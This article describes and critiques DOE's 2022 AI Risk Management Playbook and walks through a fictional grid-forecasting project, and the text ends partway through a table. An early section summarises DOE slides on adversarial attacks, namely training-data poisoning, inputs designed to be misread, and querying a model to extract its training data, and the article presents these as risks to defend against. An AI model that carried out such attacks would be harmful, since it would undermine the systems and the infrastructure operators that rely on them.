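# The US Department of Energy's AI Risk Management Playbook (2022)

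## What the playbook is, who wrote it and how it was released

The AI Risk Management Playbook is a searchable catalogue of things that can go wrong in an artificial intelligence (AI) project, with advice on preventing or limiting each one. The Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO) of the US Department of Energy (DOE) wrote it, at first for the department's own staff, and released it to the public in August 2022. The usual abbreviations, AIRMP and AI RMP, are easy to confuse with AI RMF, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. DOE's playbook is separate from that framework and from NIST's AI RMF Playbook.

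Each entry names a risk, defines it and lists mitigations, which are actions that make the risk less likely or less harmful. *Scientific Artifacts*, a web page from DOE's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has a table of such entries. One is "Business Problem Mismatch", where the goal written into the algorithm differs from the problem the organisation wants to solve. Its mitigations include asking domain experts whether AI is the best way to address the problem and presenting a business case to an oversight committee.

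DOE presented the playbook as guidance, and its slides from October 2021 put "Essential Guidance" first among the tool's features. *DOE Unveils Playbook for Building Risk Management Into AI Use, Development* (Cooper, 2022) described the public version as a reference guide for leaders of organisations. *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024), a study of how federal departments responded to White House advice on AI, quotes DOE's stated aim as "to support" responsible and trustworthy AI. None of this wording puts a duty on project teams. The mitigations can still sound like requirements, because most of them open with commands such as "ensure", "define" or "establish", and a few refer to binding rules. For example, one entry in the Oak Ridge National Laboratory table refers teams to DOE's privacy order, which would bind them even without the playbook.

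### The department and its AI office

The Department of Energy's (DOE) work goes well beyond energy policy. Its *DOE FY2022 Budget in Brief* (2021), a request for $46.2 billion, defines the department's mission as addressing energy, environmental and nuclear security challenges through science and technology. The department has 17 national laboratories, which the University of Washington's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026) lists among the partners in a current DOE programme of AI for science. The department's archived web page *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* has items on a supercomputer for maintaining the nuclear weapons stockpile, AI in fossil energy research, drug therapy, and tools that help first responders save lives and property. A catalogue of AI risks for the whole department therefore has to be general enough for teams with very little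 in common.

Rick Perry, then Secretary of Energy, set up AITO in September 2019, and its first director, Cheryl Ingstad, took office in February 2020. Its purpose at that point was growth. *Department of Energy Announces New Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office*, published by the mechanical engineers' society ASME, quotes Perry on a mission to "elevate, accelerate and expand" the department's AI work. The mission statement on the archived page similarly lists faster delivery, wider development, better coordination and more partnerships, and does not mention risk. In its newsletter of October and November 2020, however, the office wrote of an "urgent need" to recognise that data, models and algorithms also require protection. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (2022), an entry for the federal data catalogue, lists coordinating "responsible and trustworthy"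 AI first in its description of the office's job.

AITO's role was to coordinate and advise. In its plan, the Department of Energy's *FY21/22 Program Plan and FY23 Forecast* (2021), it offered "advisory and advocacy services" to the program offices, the parts of DOE that run its programmes. An AI Council was to bring together people with authority to make decisions for those offices. An office with that role would naturally produce a reference work and leave others to apply it.

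Pamela Isom directed AITO when the playbook came out. In an interview with The Business of Government (2022), a magazine from an IBM research centre, she dated her appointment to August 2021, although her signature as director on the programme plan is dated 6 July. Most of the public record of why DOE wanted the playbook and who helped with it comes from her talks and interviews. Her account is well informed, but she was responsible for the playbook.

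### The nine principles behind it

The playbook sorts its risks by a list of principles from the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which President Donald Trump signed on 3 December 2020. Unlike the playbook, the order is binding. Federal agencies "shall adhere" to nine principles when they design, develop, acquire or use AI:

1. *Lawful and respectful of our Nation's values*: the use of AI complies with the Constitution and other law, including law on privacy and civil rights.
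2. *Purposeful and performance-driven*: the benefits significantly outweigh the risks, and the agency can assess and manage those risks.
3. *Accurate, reliable, and effective*: the agency uses the AI for the kind of case it was trained on, and it works there.
4. *Safe, secure, and resilient*: the system holds up against its own weaknesses and against deliberate manipulation.
5. *Understandable*: experts, users and others, as appropriate, can make sufficient sense of how the system operates and what comes out of it.
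6. *Responsible and traceable*: people have clearly assigned roles, and the agency documents design, inputs and outputs as far as is practicable.
7. *Regularly monitored*: the agency keeps testing the system against these principles and has a way to switch it off.
8. *Transparent*: the agency discloses relevant information about its use of AI to Congress, the public and others, within the limits of privacy and security.
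9. *Accountable*: the agency enforces safeguards, audits compliance with them and trains its staff.

The order exempts AI in defence and national security systems, AI inside common commercial products such as word processors, and AI research and development, though its principles "should inform" research aimed at future federal uses. These exemptions plausibly cover much of DOE's weapons work and much of what its laboratories do. A team on an exempt project can still use the playbook, but the order does not require it to.

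For the work it covers, the order required each agency to inventory its AI uses every year, check those in operation against the order and, within 120 days of completing the inventory, plan to fix or retire any that fell short. Staff need something more concrete than a phrase like "accurate, reliable, and effective" to check a system against, and a list of specific failures under each principle is one way to provide it. Other departments were doing similar work. Lage and colleagues note that the Department of Health and Human Services released a Trustworthy AI Playbook in September 2021. They also judge that direct executive orders probably influenced departments more than the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House paper published in October 2022, after DOE released its playbook.

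### Why DOE wanted a playbook

Isom argued for the playbook mainly on security grounds. The Department of Energy's October 2021 slides begin with adversarial AI, the use of malicious techniques to deceive, degrade or invert a machine learning model. According to the slides, adversarial attacks exploit the limits of the algorithm itself and its reliance on data, whereas conventional cyberattacks depend on human errors or omissions in code. An adversarial attack can therefore succeed against software that has no bugs. An attacker with access to the training data can poison it so that the model learns the wrong thing. An attacker who can reach only the finished model can feed it inputs that it will misread, or query it until the answers reveal something about the training data. The slides list hostile states, terrorists, criminals and opportunist hackers as possible attackers.

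The slides then give questions for each stage of an AI system's life. These cover who made the processor, who compiled and labelled the data, who trained the model, and whether anyone could have subverted the training. For a deployed system, they cover whether anyone is watching for anomalies and who has access to the outputs. The last slide presents the playbook as AITO's tool for managing the risks described on the earlier slides.

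Critical infrastructure made AI risk more pressing for DOE. MeriTalk's *DoE to Release AI Risk Management Playbook in FY2023* (2022) covered remarks from March 2022 in which Isom explained that the department uses AI to help defend such infrastructure, so a weakness in the AI can leave the infrastructure exposed. She told The Business of Government that the playbook also had mitigations for "edge" devices, such as unmanned systems and personal devices, which process data where they collect it. She gave emergency responders as an example of people who depend on these devices.

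Isom's third concern was that models in use "can be distorted from the original intent", as MeriTalk quotes her. The people responsible for a model may not know this has happened, because they have already handed it over. She recommended keeping a close watch on models after deployment. She was talking about tampering, but this would also catch a model that gets worse because the world no longer resembles its training data.

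She also had ordinary failures in mind. *Advance Trustworthy AI and ML, and Identify Best Practices for Scaling AI* (Desmond, 2021) reported her warning that an organisation can have "tons and tons of data" that is still unrepresentative, and her example of a team that wanted 90% accuracy and got 80%. She said the playbook would help a team examine that kind of problem. The finished catalogue leans towards ordinary failures, since only 25 of the 138 risks counted in Stanford Law School's *Prioritizing AI Risk Analysis through DOE's AI Risk Management Playbook* come under the principle on safety and security.

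### From internal tool to public release

AITO had a version of the playbook by the summer of 2021. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO) Program Plan, Q4 FY21* (2021), which DOE put online on 1 September that year, lists the playbook among the accomplishments of fiscal year 2021. The plan also sets the goal of publishing it "for use by DOE and other agencies".

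Isom presented the playbook at a conference on 18 October 2021. MeriTalk reported that she described it as a "dynamic system" with more than 100 risks and mitigation techniques, which users could filter by lifecycle stage, type of risk and trustworthy AI principle. Only DOE users had access, but the department was working with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on a version for other federal agencies. Desmond quotes Isom as saying that those agencies would have it "soon".

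The public release took ten months. On 9 March 2022, Isom told a webinar that the playbook was not ready for public consumption and would come out in fiscal year 2023, which began in October 2022. DOE announced the public version on 15 August 2022, and Cooper noted the next day that this was earlier than the date previously given.

NIST published the second draft of its AI RMF for comment on 18 August, three days after DOE's announcement. Stanford Law School places DOE's playbook before NIST's framework, which is correct for the finished documents because NIST issued its final version in January 2023. But the two projects overlapped for most of their development. NIST began its initiative in July 2021, around the time that AITO was completing the internal tool.

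### Who else worked on it

NIST's role is the best documented. In October 2021 Isom planned to develop the playbook further with NIST and align it with the principles in NIST's framework. In March 2022 she said NIST "will be integrating aspects of the playbook" into its own work. At the release she said her office had worked closely with NIST and other partners so the playbook would complement existing frameworks and "not replace them".

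The available sources contain little about the other contributors beyond their names. According to MeriTalk, in March 2022 Isom named the Defense Department and NASA as partners, but the article doesn't specify what either did, so their involvement is little evidence of the playbook's quality. She also named the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinated federal AI policy from within the White House science office, and did so again in her interview with The Business of Government. Its help may be the same White House help she had mentioned in October. The interview adds "some industry partners" and DOE's announcement adds academia, but neither identifies them.

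The playbook is a DOE publication on which NIST worked, and a citation should not present it as a NIST document. GovExec's *Inside the Department of Energy's AI Risk Management Playbook*, from later in 2022, says DOE released it "alongside" NIST, but that text is promotional copy for a podcast sponsored by two technology companies, and a note at the end says GovExec's editorial staff were not involved. Sources closer to the original indicate that DOE released it alone. Cooper's report of the announcement says AITO released the playbook and mentions NIST only as a collaborator. Lage and colleagues, citing DOE's own page, name AITO as the sole author, and the *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), a later research paper on assessing AI risk, credits only the department.

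When DOE released the August version, Isom said her office was already planning the next one, with "additional functionalities and capabilities", and would hold town halls to collect comments from the public and other agencies. She gave no dates for either.

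## How the catalogue is organised and how good its entries are

### What an entry contains

"Fallback Procedures Risks" is one of the shorter entries in the Oak Ridge National Laboratory table, and it has the same parts as all the others. After the name comes a definition of one sentence: problems may arise if an organisation lacks robust protocols for keeping its monitoring going. Four mitigations follow:

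1. Write monitoring standards into model risk management (MRM), an organisation's standing rules for approving, validating and monitoring the models it relies on.
2. Track the model's decay over time with statistical, technical and business metrics.
3. Use "real-time circuit breakers", which set limits on the model's performance.
4. Choose a benchmark or older model in advance, to take over when the main model breaches those limits.

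Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand, and its team treats an error above 5%, averaged over a day, as a breach. Software compares each forecast with actual demand. When the average error passes 5%, the software switches to a simpler model the team chose beforehand, so the control room keeps getting forecasts while the team looks for the fault.

The 5% is invented for this example, because the entry gives no figure and no method for choosing one. It also doesn't specify who may override the switch, how often to test the fallback model, or when the main model may be put back into use. A team that copies the four mitigations into its plan still has most of the engineering to do.

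The table does not rate how likely or how severe each risk is, so a team has to rank the risks itself. The number of mitigations per risk also varies widely. "Missing Business Inputs" has one, to collaborate openly and collect feedback, while "Lack of Model Performance Assessment" has 19.

### Finding the relevant entries

The Department of Energy's October 2021 slide deck, *Cybersecurity Awareness*, lists five ways to search the playbook: by lifecycle stage, asset, project role, trustworthy AI principle and keyword. The lifecycle runs from framing the problem through data, modelling, validation and deployment to monitoring. Isom's list in MeriTalk's *DoE Director on Agency’s Plan to Advance Trustworthy AI* includes "risk type" but not assets. "Asset" and "risk type" may be two names for the same filter, since the groups in the Oak Ridge table (models, software, infrastructure and workforce)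 could be either.

A team preparing data can filter the entries by that stage, and a reviewer checking a system against the executive order can filter them by principle. Keyword search works best for people who already know what a problem is called. Few would think to search for "Hand-off Asymmetry Risks", the entry on what goes wrong when some members of a team know more about the data than the colleagues who take it over.

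The Oak Ridge table has none of this sorting information, but its first 80 entries roughly follow the order of the lifecycle, so a reader who has only the table can find the right stage by position.

### What the counts by principle mean

Stanford Law School counted how many of the playbook's 138 risks fall under each of the executive order's nine principles. The shares in the last column are calculated from those counts.

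| Principle | Risks | Share of 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, reliable, and effective | 46 | 33% |
| Safe, secure, and resilient | 25 | 18% |
| Lawful and respectful of our Nation's values | 15 | 11% |
| Accountable | 14 | 10% |
| Purposeful and performance-driven | 11 | 8% |
| Regularly monitored | 8 | 6% |
| Responsible and traceable | 8 | 6% |
| Understandable | 6 | 4% |
| Transparent | 5 | 4% |

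The first two principles account for 71 of the 138 risks, or 51%. Stanford Law School takes this as a sign of how DOE thinks about AI risk and suggests that lawyers could use the counts to set priorities when analysing AI deals. It also warns that a principle with fewer entries is not necessarily less important.

That warning deserves more weight than the suggestion, because the number of entries depends on how finely the writers divided a subject. In the Oak Ridge table, sampling methods, unrepresentative data and imbalanced classes each have their own entry, although all three concern training data that misrepresents the population. Accuracy has many entries because it can fail at many technical steps. Failing to tell people that a system is making decisions about them needs only one entry, but it may be a project's most serious fault.

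The counts add up to 138, so each risk appears under only one principle, even if it bears on several. The Oak Ridge table has 12 entries on monitoring a model in use, but Stanford Law School found only eight risks under "Regularly monitored". If the public playbook kept all 12, at least four are under other principles, and filtering by "Regularly monitored" alone would miss them.

### The Oak Ridge table and the public version

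The Oak Ridge table has 112 entries, fewer than the 138 that Stanford Law School counted. Eighty are about models, 14 about software, eight about infrastructure and ten about the workforce. The table has no headings for these groups, but its cross-references give numbers for many of the entries, and those numbers fit this grouping. Only the split between software and infrastructure required judgement. Six of the software entries repeat model entries, which leaves 106 different risks.

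The page gives no date or author, and its only heading is "Scientific Artifacts". The evidence connecting it to the playbook comes from its text. One workforce entry includes the advice "Reference the AIRMP", other entries cite DOE's privacy order, and another discusses data that the national laboratories acquire from outside. References to an executive order's trustworthy AI principles suggest that DOE wrote the text after December 2020.

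The Oak Ridge text is probably an earlier, internal version. One of its mitigations is to take a proposed solution to the "EAGB", an abbreviation that the table never explains and that would mean little to the public. In October 2021 DOE described the playbook as having "100+" risks, which fits either number. The judgements below on the quality of the entries therefore apply to the Oak Ridge text, and DOE may have corrected some of the faults before August 2022. It is safer to check a particular mitigation against DOE's own tool before citing it.

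### Where the entries are strong

The best entries are specific enough to use directly. The 19 mitigations under "Lack of Model Performance Assessment" amount to a checklist for a validator, the person who tests a model independently of its developers. The validator confirms that the training and test data are of the same type, availability and quality as the data the model will get in use, and tests the model on missing and noisy data. The documentation has to be detailed enough for an independent reviewer to replicate the model without access to its code.

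The same checklist covers leakage, an artificial overlap between a model's inputs and the answer it is supposed to predict. A model for predicting equipment failures would have this fault if its inputs included a repair code that engineers enter only after a failure. It would score very well in testing but be useless in operation. Inexperienced teams often miss leakage, so the reminder to look for it is useful.

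The entry on open-source software is similarly practical. It recommends an inventory of every open-source component, with its version, download location and the libraries it depends on. The team then ranks known vulnerabilities for fixing by severity score and whether attackers have a working exploit.

The table covers the limits of fairness measures more openly than many checklists do. "Biased Outcomes" gives two technical definitions of a fair model: its predictions are equally reliable for every group, or its rates of false positives and false negatives are equal across groups. "Model Fairness Risks" then warns that such measures are often incompatible.

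For example, suppose that 50 of the 100 people in group A and 20 of the 100 people in group B will have the outcome a model predicts. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the people who will have the outcome, and 80% of the people it flags will have it.

- In group A it flags 50 people, 40 of them correctly. The other 10 come from the 50 people who will not have the outcome, a false positive rate of 20%.
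- In group B it flags 20 people, 16 of them correctly. The other 4 come from 80 people, a false positive rate of 5%.

The model's flags are equally reliable in both groups, but a person in group A who will not have the outcome is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a similar person in group B. As long as the underlying rates differ and the model makes some mistakes, the team cannot equalise all of these measures, so it has to choose one and defend the choice. The playbook is right to raise this, but it does not help a team choose a measure for a particular kind of decision.

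### Errors, repeats and borrowed language

Some of the faults are editorial and do little harm beyond wasting some of the reader's time. Six entries appear twice, with slightly different wording the second time. They cover security requirements, data vendors, the solution environment, integration, scalability and adversarial attacks. The entry on backup systems refers readers to model risk 14 for risk ratings, but that subject is number 7, and number 14 is about verifying data. "Black Box AI" recommends the same Microsoft toolkit twice in identical words.

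Contradictions between entries matter more. According to "Model Performance Evaluation Risks", changes that result from an approved retraining method do not count as changes to the model. But according to "Performance Monitoring Reporting Risks", such retraining can shift the importance of the model's inputs so much that it "could be tantamount to a model change". A team that retrains every week needs to know which rule to follow, because a change to the model may call for a new review.

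Some advice in "Scalability Risks" could be dangerous. When a model's metrics fall outside their limits, the entry recommends automating both the update and its approval so that a new version can return to production quickly. But bad metrics may be a sign that someone has poisoned the incoming data, and a model retrained on that data would go into service without anyone checking it. Switching to a known model, as the fallback entry recommends, is safer.

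About half of the 80 model entries also include some version of the instruction to define standards for the risk in question and include them in MRM. This is reasonable advice for an organisation that has an MRM programme, but it leaves an organisation without one to write standards with little guidance on what they should contain.

The mitigation in "Algorithmic Bias Risk" would not help a team worried about unfair decisions, because it addresses a different kind of bias. The entry's definition begins with algorithms that harm certain groups of people, but then moves to random forests, a technique that combines many decision trees, and their tendency to favour input variables with many possible values. This statistical bias has no necessary connection with discrimination. The only mitigation offered is a new variant of random forest, which its inventors tested on 20 datasets.

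Several entries recommend products by name. Microsoft's toolkits for fairness, explanation, error analysis and privacy appear repeatedly, and the security entries name services from Radware and Blue Hexagon. The Department of Energy slides have a standard disclaimer that naming a product does not imply endorsement, but the Oak Ridge table has none. The table describes all four Microsoft toolkits as open source, so a team can try them without buying anything. A team should treat all the named products as examples from around 2021 and compare them with what is available now.

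Much of the language seems to come from banking. Entries warn of lost revenue and market downturns, recommend auditing open-source code during mergers and acquisitions, and borrow five questions about explaining models from the Bank of England. One mitigation is "reject inference", which lenders use to account for rejected applicants, whose repayment record they never see. In "Model Supervision Risks", "supervisors" first seems to mean regulators, who will not expect a model to be right every time, and then the staff who settle doubtful decisions.

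DOE teams have to translate such passages or skip them. The borrowing probably also helped, because the validation checklist, the strongest part of the table, uses the same vocabulary.

The worst advice is in "Data Privacy Risks", which describes synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) as "fully anonymous and thus exempt" from European and Californian data protection law. It suggests making the data with generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce records that a second network can't tell from real ones. Because the first network learns from real people's records, it can reproduce an unusual one almost unchanged. If a synthetic record can identify someone, it is not anonymous, and the argument for the exemption fails.

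Other passages in the table also count against the claim. The same entry warns that a model can produce new data "that could be considered private" and that needs protection. It also recommends a Microsoft toolkit for making synthetic data with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person. That protection would be unnecessary if all synthetic data were already anonymous. A team should test synthetic data for re-identification and ask its privacy office before relying on any exemption.

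The *Responsible AI Question Bank*, a paper from outside DOE, says the playbook gives extensive guidance on risks and mitigations but lacks integration with other standards and frameworks. The paper presents a rival tool, which is a motive for looking for gaps. The Oak Ridge text partly supports the criticism. Individual entries point to outside resources such as the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of software flaws, but the table doesn't systematically map its entries to any outside standard.

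### How much of it is about energy

Very little of the Oak Ridge table is specific to energy, and no entry deals with electricity grids, power plants or fuel supply. The examples come from clinical trials, hospital radiology, recruitment and call centres. The DOE-specific material is administrative. It covers the privacy order, the chief privacy officer, federal rules on buying information technology, and the need to secure the government's rights in data that a national laboratory acquires. Other agencies can therefore use the table, but a grid operator would have to work out alone how an error in a forecast or a control signal could affect the physical system.

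The Oak Ridge table also lacks the material on edge devices that Isom described to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. Its closest entry, "Broken Human-Machine Interface", mentions sensors and other internet-connected devices but is mainly about whether users can understand a system's behaviour. Isom spoke in 2022, while her office was finalising the public version, so the edge material may be among the risks in that version that the table omits.

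Other parts of DOE have since built their AI risk work around the energy system. An assessment by the department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER), reported by ExecutiveGov, lists ten categories of AI use in energy, including forecasting, predictive maintenance, active controls and resource exploration. Its risk categories include unintentional failures of AI and adversarial attacks against it. In April 2026 the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced Mjölnir, a facility for evaluating AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. A team working on the grid needs that kind of testing in addition to the playbook's general list.

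## Taking an AI project through the playbook, step by step

In this example, a fictional grid operator wants a machine learning model to forecast the next day's electricity demand so that it can schedule enough power stations. Demand peaks at 2,000 MW, and the operator's existing statistical model is off by 3% on average, or 60 MW at the peak. These figures are also invented, but the playbook entries are real and come from the Oak Ridge table.

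The team first has to choose among the table's more than 100 entries. The table has no rule for doing this, and the filters that the Department of Energy described narrow the list without ranking what remains. The team works through the entries stage by stage and writes down why it sets any aside, so that a reviewer can tell an entry the team judged irrelevant from one it never read. It drops "Data Labeling Issues" because nobody labels demand data by hand. It drops "Model Fairness Risks" because the model predicts total demand, but notes that it should reconsider if the operator ever uses the forecasts to choose which districts lose power.

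### Framing: the metric to beat and the risk tier

"Missing Business Drivers" recommends defining success as a "metric to beat", so that the organisation can judge whether the improvement is worth the effort. The obvious choice here is an average error below 3%. To calculate the average error, the team takes the size of each hour's error as a percentage of that hour's actual demand and averages the results.

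That measure penalizes a forecast 50 MW too high and one 50 MW too low equally, although the two errors have different consequences for a grid. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (Hong and Lee, 2026) explains that a high forecast wastes fuel and money, while a low one can force the operator to buy emergency power or, in extreme cases, cut customers off. Suppose each megawatt of shortage costs four times as much as a megawatt of surplus. The cheapest choice is then to schedule enough power to cover demand 4/(4+1), or 80%, of the time, so the middle forecast is too low.

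Measuring only shortages is also a problem, because a model can reduce them by forecasting too much every day. In one of Hong and Lee's experiments on California's grid, training a model to avoid shortages raised its average over-forecast from 109 MW to 1,862 MW. The invented team therefore sets three conditions. The average error must be below 3%, the forecasts must not be consistently too high or too low, and the spare capacity needed to cover the shortfall in 99.5% of hours must be smaller than with the old model.

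The team should put a date on these conditions before it tests anything. If the measure of success first appears in the results report, the team may have picked it because the model did well on it. A reviewer should also check that the old model's 3% comes from the same period as the new model's score.

The team must also give the model a risk tier from 1 (least risk) to 5 (most risk). "Misunderstood Risk Rating Requirements" names three things to consider: the model's complexity, its materiality (how much is at stake) and how heavily the organisation relies on it. The entry on outdated MRM adds likelihood. Neither has a formula for combining them, and the choice of formula can decide the result:

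- The team scores materiality at 5, complexity at 3 and reliance at 3. The average is 3.7, which rounds to tier 4.
- If the highest score decides, the model is in tier 5.
- If the team multiplies a likelihood of 2 by a severity of 5, it gets 10 out of a possible 25. With five points to a tier, that is tier 2.

The tier matters because other entries use the risk rating to set how often the team reports on the model, how thorough the design review is and how far validators can rely on the developers' own tests. This gives developers who want to move quickly a reason to prefer the formula that produces a 2.

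Tier 5 is also confusing, because "Issue Log and Resolution Risks" describes it as the level at which "the system should be shutdown entirely". That mixes up how much harm a model could do with how badly it is performing today. A grid forecast is important from its first day in use, but that is no reason to shut it down. The team therefore gives the model a fixed tier and rates the severity of each incident separately. It chooses tier 4 and records that engineers check each forecast before the schedule goes out. If the operator later drops that check, reliance on the model rises and the team has to rate it again.

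A real DOE team would separately determine whether the model is high-impact AI, which the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) covers.

### Data: where it came from and whether it includes heat waves

The team has hourly demand from the operator's meters and temperatures from a commercial weather service, both for 2018 to 2024. "Missing Data and Pipeline Verification" recommends a provenance document that records the data's origin and every change to it, with a time stamp for each source.

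The time stamp is especially important in forecasting. Suppose the operator has to finish its forecast by 10:00 the day before, the deadline for schedules in California's day-ahead market. At that hour it has only a weather forecast. If the team trains and tests the model on the temperatures recorded later, the model will do better in testing than in use, because the test data contain no weather forecast errors. The provenance document should therefore show when each value became available as well as the hour it describes.

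Two entries apply to heat waves. "Data Set Selection Risks" warns that historical data may not prepare a model for emergencies, and "Lack of Data Representativeness" recommends testing whether the data represent the population of interest. To apply them, the team needs a definition it can use to count heat waves in its data. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (Debnath and Mia, 2026) defines a heat wave as at least three consecutive days with maximum temperatures above the 95th percentile for that calendar month. Across the paper's five American and European grids, heat waves and cold snaps together made up only 6.2% to 9.8% of the test hours.

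The invented team finds seven heat waves by this definition between 2018 and 2023, covering 33 of 2,191 days (1.5%). But the definition counts days that are hot for their month, including a warm week in April. Only three of the heat waves, totaling 14 days, came in summer, when air conditioning pushes demand to its peak.

The playbook doesn't help the team decide whether 14 days are enough, and its remedies don't fit this project well. "Imbalanced Data Set" is about sorting things into classes, whereas this model predicts a quantity. The team can't collect more past heat waves, but it can give the model better information about those already in the data. According to *Nonlinear Temperature Sensitivity of Residential Electricity Demand* (2025), prolonged heat increases the need for cooling beyond the effect of the current temperature. Adding the average temperature over the previous three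 days as an input might capture some of this.

Past data may still not be enough. *Optimized SVR Framework for Electric Load Forecasting* (2025) gives the example of the Pacific Northwest in June 2021, when temperatures rose far beyond their historical variability. The team should note the temperature of the hottest day in its training data, because it will need that number once the model is running.

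Data cleaning can make the shortage worse. "Data Quality Risks" covers detecting and correcting outliers, but a crude rule could mistake the peaks of a heat wave for meter errors and delete them. A simple check is to count the heat wave days before and after cleaning, since a drop means the cleaning has removed the days most important to the model.

### Modelling and validation: 1.2% or 2%?

The team first picks 20% of the days at random for testing and trains the model on the rest. The error is 1.2%, or 24 MW at the peak. The team then trains the model on data from 2018 to 2023 and tests it on 2024, and the error is 2%, or 40 MW at the peak.

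The difference arises because neighbouring days are so similar. On PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States, Debnath and Mia found a correlation of 0.99 between demand in one hour and demand 24 hours later. With a random 20% test set, 96% of test days have at least one neighbour in the training data, because the chance that both neighbours are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The model can therefore estimate a missing Tuesday from Monday and Wednesday, but in real use it has to forecast Tuesday without Wednesday's data.

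*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) describes the same effect in data from a Canadian coast guard ship. Training and test scores were close for all six models when the data was split randomly, but they diverged sharply for the models that combine many decision trees when it was split by date. Close scores on a random split are therefore weak evidence that a model will work in the future.

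Overlapping inputs can also leak information, as *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) explains. Suppose the model uses the previous 168 hours to make each forecast. If the team cuts the data into these week-long windows before splitting it into training and test sets, hours from the test period can end up in the training windows.

Some of the gap could have another cause, such as 2024 being a harder year to forecast. The team checks by running the old model on 2024 and again gets 3%, which makes that explanation less likely. Random splits don't make every model look more accurate than it is. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared random testing with testing in time order, using training sets of matched size, and found that the two agreed on currency market data.

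The new model still beats the old one, but by 20 MW at the peak instead of 36 MW. If the old model's error had been 1.8%, the random split would have led the operator to replace a better model with a worse one.

A team that already suspected the problem would find support in the playbook, but the playbook probably wouldn't alert a team that didn't. No entry recommends splitting the data by date. "Missing Evaluation Metrics" comes closest, with its advice to determine whether the model will predict well on "new and future data". "Overfitting and Underfitting" also mentions failure on data collected in the future. But "Missing Cross-Validation Checks" could reassure a careless team, because it calls for test data "completely distinct" from the training data. A random split satisfies that literally, since no day is in both sets. The leakage warning in the validator's checklist concerns a different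 fault, inputs that overlap with the answer.

A stronger test repeats the split by date many times, which shows whether a good result depends on one lucky year. Hong and Lee started with 180 days of data, retrained their models every 90 days on all the data up to that point, and tested them on the days that followed.

The weather in the test period matters too. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) tested on a period in Texas that included an Arctic outbreak, a summer heat dome and a cold snap. The invented operator had no summer heat wave in 2024, so its 2% result reflects ordinary weather.

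"Lack of Sensitivity and Scenario Analysis" should have prompted the team to hold back each of its three summer heat waves in turn and test the model on it. The team instead reported only one average. A reviewer should question any grid model's validation report that lacks a separate result for extreme weather. Debnath and Mia reported such results, and found that a standard neural network's 90% ranges contained actual demand only 64.7% of the time during heat waves. Their paper is inconsistent about whether its test data include the Texas storm of February 2021, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

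### Deployment: connections, code, permissions and rights

"Integration Risks" recommends testing the model together with the systems on either side of it, and warns that errors can arise when an organisation uses old systems or moves a model from one programming environment to another. The team has to work out which errors could occur on its own grid. For example, the scheduling software may use local time while the model uses universal time, which would shift the whole forecast by several hours. The software also needs 23 or 25 hourly values instead of 24 on the days when the clocks change, and tests run only on ordinary days would miss errors caused by this.

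The team also inventories its third-party code, as the entry on open-source software recommends. The entry's ranking of known vulnerabilities has no cut-off, so the team has to decide which ones to fix before launch. An inventory that hasn't been updated since launch is a bad sign, because researchers keep finding flaws in old components.

"Too Many Permissions" mainly recommends narrowing the gap between the permissions a system has and the ones it uses. This model needs to read demand and weather data and write its forecasts to one place. It doesn't need access to the systems that control power stations. If it runs under an administrator's account because that was easier during development, an attacker who takes over the model also gets the administrator's access.

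A team can easily overlook legal rights when it turns a prototype into a working system. The weather company's licence might allow research but not daily operations, or might end with the pilot project. The entry on legal alignment recommends involving lawyers in designing the system. If the lawyers don't see the contract until launch week, the operator may have to renegotiate with a supplier it already depends on.

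### Monitoring: a heat wave and the fallback model

The next July, a heat wave is hotter than any day in the training data, and the error rises from 2% to 5%, or 100 MW at the peak. "Model Instability" covers the two kinds of drift that cause this. One is data drift, since the temperatures are outside the range the model was trained on. After several hot days, people also use more cooling at the same temperature than the model predicts, and this change in the relation between temperature and demand is called concept drift.

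The team had set a limit of 4% average error over a day. The error exceeds that limit, and the software switches back to the old forecasting model, as "Fallback Procedures Risks" recommends. An automatic limit is a sensible precaution because people watching for rare failures tend to become desensitised, as *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (2025) points out. Its abstract also stresses that a fallback must work quickly enough in an emergency.

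Switching to the old model based on forecast error is slow. The operator issues Tuesday's forecast at 10:00 on Monday, before Monday's afternoon peak, and can calculate Monday's full error only after midnight. The old model's first forecast is therefore for Wednesday, which leaves the operator with bad forecasts for two hot days. A warning based on the inputs would be faster. "Model Performance Controls and Governance Risks" recommends testing for inputs unlike the training data, and the team has already recorded the hottest day in that data. If tomorrow's forecast temperature is higher, the software can alert the engineers before they issue the schedule.

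Another weakness of the 4% limit is that the old model may be even worse in a heat wave. If its error rises to 6%, or 120 MW, switching to it adds 20 MW of error. The old model's 3% error is an average over ordinary conditions, so it doesn't show how the model performs in a heat wave. The operator should keep both models running and compare their recent errors before switching. The playbook suggests comparing a model with a benchmark in the same entry on performance controls, but it doesn't mention that the fallback might fail in the same conditions as the main model.

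No entry gives a numerical limit. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* gives example figures, such as stopping a medical system's recommendations when its error rate exceeds 2%, but a grid operator can't simply adopt them. Hong and Lee cite an outside analysis that put the California operator's own day-ahead error at 4.55% during a heat wave in July 2024. That error would also have exceeded a 4% limit, although the same analysis found that commercial forecasts had an error of 2.65%.

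### The issue log

The team now opens an item in its issue log. "Issue Log and Resolution Risks" sets out three stages: give the model a tier, assess severity by comparing the fault with normal operation, and identify the prescribed action. The tier is 4. The severity is the difference between 40 MW and 100 MW, so the forecast is 60 MW worse at the peak. The entry then lists four possible responses without defining them. In this case they could mean:

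| Response | What the operator would do |
|---|---|
| Accept | Keep using the new model in heat waves, because the old one is no better |
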